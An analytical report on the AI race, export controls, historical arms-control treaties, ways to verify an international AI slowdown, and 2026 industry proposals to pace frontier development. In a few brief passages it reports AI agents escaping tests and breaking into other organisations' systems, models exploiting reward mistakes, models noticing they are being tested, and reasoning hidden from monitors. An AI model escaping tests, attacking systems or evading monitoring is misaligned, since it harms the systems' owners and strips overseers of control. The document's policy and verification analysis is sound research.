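The race to the top seems to last longest where laws require the safety practices that companies had been copying from each other. According to GovAI, the company frameworks provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. When competitors must also publish their safety plans, a developer no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by publishing its own. Most of these rules require disclosure, though, so a company can comply with them and still race.

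Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but has to advance the technology to lead. Anthropic has made the world safer only if the precautions others copied from it outweigh the speed it added to AI development, and nobody has measured either.

### American policy and export controls

Governments have been more open than companies about wanting to win. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. The next month the government restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits.

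President Biden's 2023 executive order also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and days later made "global AI dominance" an aim of federal policy. His administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, promised faster construction of data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI to allies, but also tests of frontier models for national security risks.

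Rivalry with China can't by itself explain why Trump dropped the reporting rule, because Biden wrote the rule while facing the same rival. A party with a general dislike of regulation had since taken office. Another explanation, from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is that alarmist talk about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash, after which the opportunities of AI drove many political decisions. Competition gave officials an argument for deregulation, but they may have wanted to deregulate anyway.

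The US government moved partly back towards controlling AI in 2026, while the rivalry continued. By June, Trump had signed an executive order giving the government a somewhat larger role in overseeing AI. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). A government that wants to stay ahead can still restrict its own companies when it thinks their products threaten national security.

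US export policy has wavered despite the talk of dominance. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to meet earlier limits. That summer it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. Officials defended the sales partly as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Selling a rival better chips would have made little sense if they believed that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, so they seem at least partly to have been competing for market share.

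Export controls could make it easier or harder to slow down AI development. They could give the United States a lead long enough to pause safely, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, though in that model the laggard may keep racing. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually remove the lead. They also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that an American proposal to slow down is about safety.

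### What China's plans and spending show

In 2017, China's State Council called for the country to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. This is a plan to lead the AI industry, which a country can do without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

Later documents focus on adoption. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to health care. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI chips and software, and also warned of unprecedented risks. Chinese regulators require public chatbots to pass a security review, which mainly covers political content but also slows releases.

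Chinese spending is large but far below American levels. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and a chip fund set up in 2024 had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Alibaba, a leading Chinese cloud company, promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Together these total about $108 billion, less than a sixth of what the big American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

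These figures are weak evidence about intentions. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips, so they might spend much more if they could. Published plans also leave out secret military work. Some companies' goals are more ambitious than those in state documents. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as its goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. Overall, the evidence suggests a determined effort to catch up, become self-sufficient and spread AI through the economy. It doesn't show a state-led sprint to superintelligence, but it doesn't rule one out.

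### Does talk of a race create one?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make governments feel insecure, discourage them from discussing safety with each other, and make caution look like surrender. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims of a race with China to superintelligence had little support in China's actions, but might become true if China responded to them.

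Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had that kind of effect on the United States. Some people and companies also benefit from talk of a race. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the US government to protect it from state regulation and let it train on copyrighted material.

Goldstein, by contrast, regards US-China rivalry as a major driver of AI development and criticises Anthropic for never mentioning China in its June 2026 report on slowing down. He thinks China is determined to erase the American advantage in compute and that its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the United States, so it would probably not join a pause. His evidence is stronger for the rivalry than for China's motives. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is far less than a pause but suggests some shared interest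 in safety.

Both sides can be partly right. China's plan to lead in AI dates from 2017, before American politicians talked much about superintelligence, so the rhetoric did not create the rivalry. But it could lead the two countries to think they are competing for a single decisive victory rather than for sales of chips and factory software. Restrictions such as export controls then make a decisive contest seem more plausible to the country they target.

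Surveys suggest that neither researchers nor the public uniformly support a race. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted more work on safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible. A large majority also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about safety rules didn't specify whether China would slow down too, and some of the 80% might have answered differently if told that it would not.

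## Past agreements between rivals and what an AI agreement could verify

Some of those Americans might accept a slower pace if they could be sure China had slowed down too. Rival governments have faced this problem before, over atomic bombs, battleships, biological weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Their agreements differed in how many parties had to cooperate, how much a country could gain by cheating, whether others could see the cheating, how they could respond, and how they dealt with countries that stayed out.

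### Atomic bombs and missiles

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. It would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its own bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

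Only two countries really had to agree to the Baruch Plan, and its penalties were stronger on paper than those of any later agreement discussed here. But a few hidden bombs could have decided a war against a rival that had disarmed. The plan was also unequal, because the Americans would keep their knowledge of how to build a bomb whatever happened, while the Soviet Union would have to stop before it had learned and let foreign inspectors into a closed country. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, so better wording probably would not have saved the plan.

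By 1972 the two arsenals were roughly equal, and both sides had spy satellites. That May, the two sides froze the number of their land-based missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Missile silos are hard to hide from satellites, so each side could count the other's without permission, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. Cheating by a few missiles would have gained either side little, since the other could still retaliate and could start building again.

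The agreement's weakness was that it limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands of warheads in total.

A 1987 treaty went further and banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia for years of building a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had many missiles of the banned type.

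### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, and with a few exceptions started no new battleships for ten years. They had no inspectors, and the only penalty for cheating was that the other countries could start building again. That was enough for a while, because a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch.

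Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than their governments declared. Germany, which was outside the treaty, built a fast armoured ship that prompted France to design new battleships. Japan's navy resented its lower limit, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then built the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history. Foreign navies knew it was under construction but badly underestimated its size.

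### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

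The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because officials thought such weapons added little to nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Other countries could detect little of this, because a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

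### Ozone

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. They later agreed to stop using CFCs altogether. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries had to join to keep access to the market. Developing countries got ten extra years and money to pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes it could sell instead. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and members have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol covers.

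This was an easier problem than an arms race. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would be worth more to Americans than they cost even if no other country made them. In terms of the race models, restraint was the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did.

Cheating still occurred. In 2018, scientists who sample the air reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they soon traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Members could accept a delay of about six years in detection because the ozone layer changes slowly.

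### Why some of these agreements lasted

| | Parties that mattered | Gain from cheating | Could others see it? | Penalty | Outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 2 | possibly decisive | only with intrusive inspection | severe, on paper | few had the means | no agreement |
| Missile limits | 2 | small | yes, mostly by satellite | a renewed arms race | China | decades of limits, some breaches |
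| Washington treaty | 5 | moderate | ships yes, details no | a renewed arms race | Germany | limits until 1936 |
| Biological weapons | many | uncertain | hardly | almost none | few | huge secret violation |
| Montreal Protocol | many | small | yes, after some years | loss of trade | had reason to join | nearly complete phase-out |

In the agreements that worked for a decade or more, members could usually detect a serious violation before it gave the violator a decisive advantage. Both arms treaties relied on each side's freedom to respond to a violation more than on formal penalties. A country's position relative to its rivals also affected its willingness to accept limits. Soviet leaders refused a deal in 1946 that would have left them behind, then accepted limits once they had caught up. China's government might object to a freeze for the same reason while its developers are months behind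 American ones.

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, because there are more possible explanations than cases. These cases are also famous partly because they ended so clearly. And governments most easily give up what they don't much want, so a treaty may last only because no party was tempted to break it.

An AI agreement would resemble the missile agreements in having few parties, since two governments and a handful of companies control most frontier development. But the possible gain from cheating is closer to what it was with the atomic bomb in 1946, at least for anyone who believes a lead could become permanent. An agreement would therefore depend heavily on how early others could detect a violation.

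### Chips and data centres

Inspectors could most easily start with chips, because few companies make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose following each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halting production at any plant that inspectors can't track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could start counting existing chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers measures against smuggling that governments could introduce within about a year using existing powers and technology. It assesses their cost only qualitatively.

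A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places send it a message, and the time it takes to answer shows the farthest away it could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives after two milliseconds must come from within 200 kilometres of the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs chips with better security.

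The chips that companies already have are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, finding hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Hidden sites could then be small enough to look like any other building, while chips already being monitored would stay monitored.

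*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s hidden on the seabed. Existing cables could supply the power, and seawater would cool the chips. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many common faults need someone to replug or clean a part by hand. A rich state could install many spares, but it would probably find an underground site or a disguised factory easier.

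### Training runs

Inspectors can know where a data centre is without knowing what its chips are doing, much as foreign navies knew about the *Yamato* but not its size. The main way to check is to account for all of the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares how it used them, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs. Any chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden training run.

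A small unexplained share of chip time matters more when there are more chips. Suppose inspectors can't account for 1% of the chips' time, and each chip runs at 40% of an H100's top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In that time, the site with 10,000 chips could perform about 10²³ operations a month, far too few to train a frontier model. A million chips, fewer than OpenAI already used at the end of 2025, could perform about 10²⁵ a month, more than it took to train Kimi K2.5.

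Inspectors could narrow the gap in several ways. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection outside the group. The operator could still use them to answer customers' questions, which requires moving little data, but could not easily combine them with thousands of other chips to train a large model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a cluster so that both sides can check it later. If inspectors still can't tell what chips are doing, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires the operator to switch them off.

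Most of this technology is not ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

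- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

They think that determined states could get around the first three until research makes substantial progress. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely. Biopreparat stayed secret for about fifteen years despite its size. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated physical inspection as something governments could use immediately, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

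### Unreleased models and automated research

A developer can use a model for months before the public sees it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes three such models that Anthropic disclosed in December. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the newest of the three scored 186.3 and the company's best released model scored 179.4. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

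To check unreleased models, evaluators would need access to them and some assurance that they were testing the right ones. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can see into, and the program can confirm that the model under test has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. A company could also fail to disclose a model, so inspectors would need the chip-hour accounts to check whether it had trained others.

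The speed of automated research is the hardest thing to check, because it has no agreed unit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR had unusually good access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, but both METR and Anthropic researchers remained quite unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

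Computing power is easier to count than research progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, divide the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, and publish the totals after an outside audit. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities. Their rough estimate is that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, but it would give governments time to arrange something more lasting.

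Companies would have an obvious reason to classify capabilities research as harmless. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss some capabilities research. A longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a report every two weeks describing, for instance, 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute labelled harmless really went to capabilities research, each report would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 3% did, the chance would be 60% for one report and 99% after five. These figures assume that readers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

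Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or two fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be far below the 64% in their example.

### Why limits on computing power may fail

Laws and treaty proposals often apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations, commonly 10²⁶. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this would affect its own models more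 than most rivals' because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

A lower threshold is much harder to enforce. At the speed assumed above, a site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, needs about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations but only 29 days to perform 10²⁵. A site a tenth of that size, which would be far easier to hide, could perform 10²⁵ operations in 290 days.

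Better methods keep lowering the number of operations needed for a given result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold, or nearly a halving every year. Patel and Han used far less computing power than frontier developers do, so the rate at the frontier may be different.

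The day after McCandlish's statement, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones, and that the important quantity is the computing power needed for dangerous abilities. This reply weakens backslashN's conclusion, but the problem remains because an agreement would have to last for years while that amount fell.

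*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses what to limit instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

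Loss has a real advantage over a compute cap, because it falls when methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A developer can also measure it before the second stage of training begins. But Kaplan thinks that loss misses too much of what makes a model capable, as some of OpenAI's older models show:

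| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the training objective or the final steps of training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice such a crude trick,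 but they worry about subtler ones.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit mistakes in its rewards. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. This is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in training larger models. OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

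Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. A finished model's ability is harder to disguise than its loss, since the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to the auditors. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, but they want to combine it with limits on research into better methods. Otherwise developers would accumulate unused improvements, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up with the old trend very quickly.

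Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to limits on a single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap covers all of that work. Developers at a hidden site with 10,000 chips might reproduce a method discovered elsewhere, but they would have trouble discovering one themselves.

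### Inspection and secrecy

Closer inspection of a developer exposes more information that could be stolen. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details were confidential and might speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose the removal. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which may be reasonable when the evaluator is friendly and in the same country. But Chinese and American officials would have little reason to trust evaluators from each other's countries.

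The redactions may also have made the world a little safer, if the missing details would have helped other developers move faster. An agreement to slow down could instead speed up development if its inspectors spread the best methods to everyone.

Concerns about secrecy have ended attempts at verification before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk and would still not catch cheats. Missile inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build one. Inspecting AI could reveal more, because a model is a file that a thief could copy, and reading the code may be the only sure way to find out what a training run is for.

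Engineers are trying to let inspectors check a developer's work without seeing its contents. The developer could hand over a mathematical fingerprint of each model and training job, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. Inspectors would then choose a few jobs at random, and a small computer cluster that both sides trusted would rerun them and report only whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues say that such clusters still need to be built. Each side would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips, and a Chinese government might doubt this of any chip that an American company designed. Baker and colleagues also warn that a badly designed system could leak secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it.

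How much access inspectors need depends on what they have to confirm. They need only a power meter and a camera to confirm that a data centre is switched off. They may need to record its network traffic to confirm that it is serving customers and not training a new model, and they might have to read its researchers' code to confirm that nobody is developing better algorithms. A strict and simple halt could therefore be easier to verify than a moderate limit with many exceptions, though it would be harder to negotiate.

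Companies have also voluntarily released information they used to guard closely. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's training figures hurt the company competitively. These disclosures help rivals judge each other's progress, but they can't replace verification, because each company chose what to release and nobody outside checked it.

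### Countries and companies that stay outside

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out, and an AI agreement could try to do the same by refusing outsiders chips, chip-making machines and rented computing power. Most proposals include few such restrictions. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips and only one would stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries. Leaving out rentals could matter a lot, because a company that can't buy chips can often rent them in another country.

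A ban on sales would be powerful if the members included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which together control most of the supply chain. It would hurt even China, since Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does. But like the current export controls, it would give China more reason to build its own supply chain. CFC producers had an easier choice, because they could sell substitutes. Members of an AI agreement might offer outsiders something similar, such as cheap access to tested models, much as the leader shares other discoveries with the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model.

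Even a successful ban on chips would only delay outsiders. Suppose members stop at a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach, and better methods cut that number by two thirds every year. An outsider that can manage only 10²⁵ operations will reach the same level in about two years without buying any new chips. If the number falls by only a third each year, it will take between five and six years.

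Members affect how fast outsiders catch up. Some proposals would require members to publish their improvements so that none gained a secret advantage, but outsiders could then use the improvements too. If members kept the improvements secret, spies might steal them or employees might leave with them. Slowing research into better methods would avoid both problems, but inspectors would find this limit the hardest to check.

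Members could also agree in advance on what to do if an outsider starts to catch up. A naval treaty in the 1930s let its members build more ships if an outsider did. An AI agreement might let members speed up once inspectors or intelligence agencies had good evidence that an outsider was within a few months of them. This might persuade a cautious government to join, but members would have to agree on what counts as good evidence. Someone who wanted to end the agreement would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the outsider's progress, much as the US Air Force exaggerated the Soviet missile threat.

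## The attempt to slow frontier AI development in 2026

Rivals have not yet negotiated an agreement like this, but in 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI asked for the means to make one. On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them have signed. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

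Employees signed alongside company leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Axios calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that fits a stag hunt better. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It gives stag hunters the assurance they need, but would not stop anyone from cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing also required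 little of the signatories, and employees can't make promises for their employers.

That summer several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

### Amodei's September plan

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

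Amodei had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He now thought that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank supervisors work this way.
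2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. A developer is more likely to accept a limit if evaluators can check that its rivals are keeping to it, though evaluators do not slow development by themselves.

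For the third step, Amodei described increasingly difficult agreements, summarized in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War missile limits and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both sides slow down. But if two countries start level and one's AI doubles in capability each year while the other's grows by 50%, the slower country's AI will be only 56% as capable as the faster one's after two years.

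The replies came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and soon said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. He heads Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

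David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Voluntary restraint would have been good evidence of sincerity, but a refusal would have revealed little about their motives, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing even if it sincerely wants everyone to slow down.

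Trump resisted calls for new safety rules, and his administration did not want to lose the American lead over China. Parekh writes that Washington dismissed the September proposal as a hoax. The second step of Amodei's plan therefore lacked the government support that he had said some forms of coordination would need.

### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for an injunction and three times their damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next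 day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, but they have to show that the companies made an agreement, since US law allows rivals to reach the same decision independently. When Altman, Musk and Hassabis first replied publicly to Amodei, they named no speed, date or model to hold back, which may make an agreement on pace harder to prove.

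Loury's model of a patent race shows why such agreements are legally suspect. If two firms competing for a prize of 100 agree to halve their spending, each expects a profit of 37.5 instead of 25. But customers get the invention later, and the firms could call the delay a safety measure even if it made no one safer.

Even a sincere safety argument may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under US antitrust law. An engineers' society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to delay AI models could face the same objection, while an agreement on how to test them would be easier to defend.

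This uncertainty might discourage useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial. A Lawfare article makes a similar argument about a coordinated pause, and quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

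Antitrust specialists mostly oppose a special exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' views on agreements to slow AI. The most common view was that existing law could distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but that official guidance would help. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation to any agreement between companies. At least one would consider an exemption, for fear that explicit coordination would otherwise become a slippery slope. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so their views may not represent the profession.

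One suggested form of guidance is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop consumers from suing. Congress could protect companies from private suits by passing an antitrust exemption, but the exemption might also protect a cartel.

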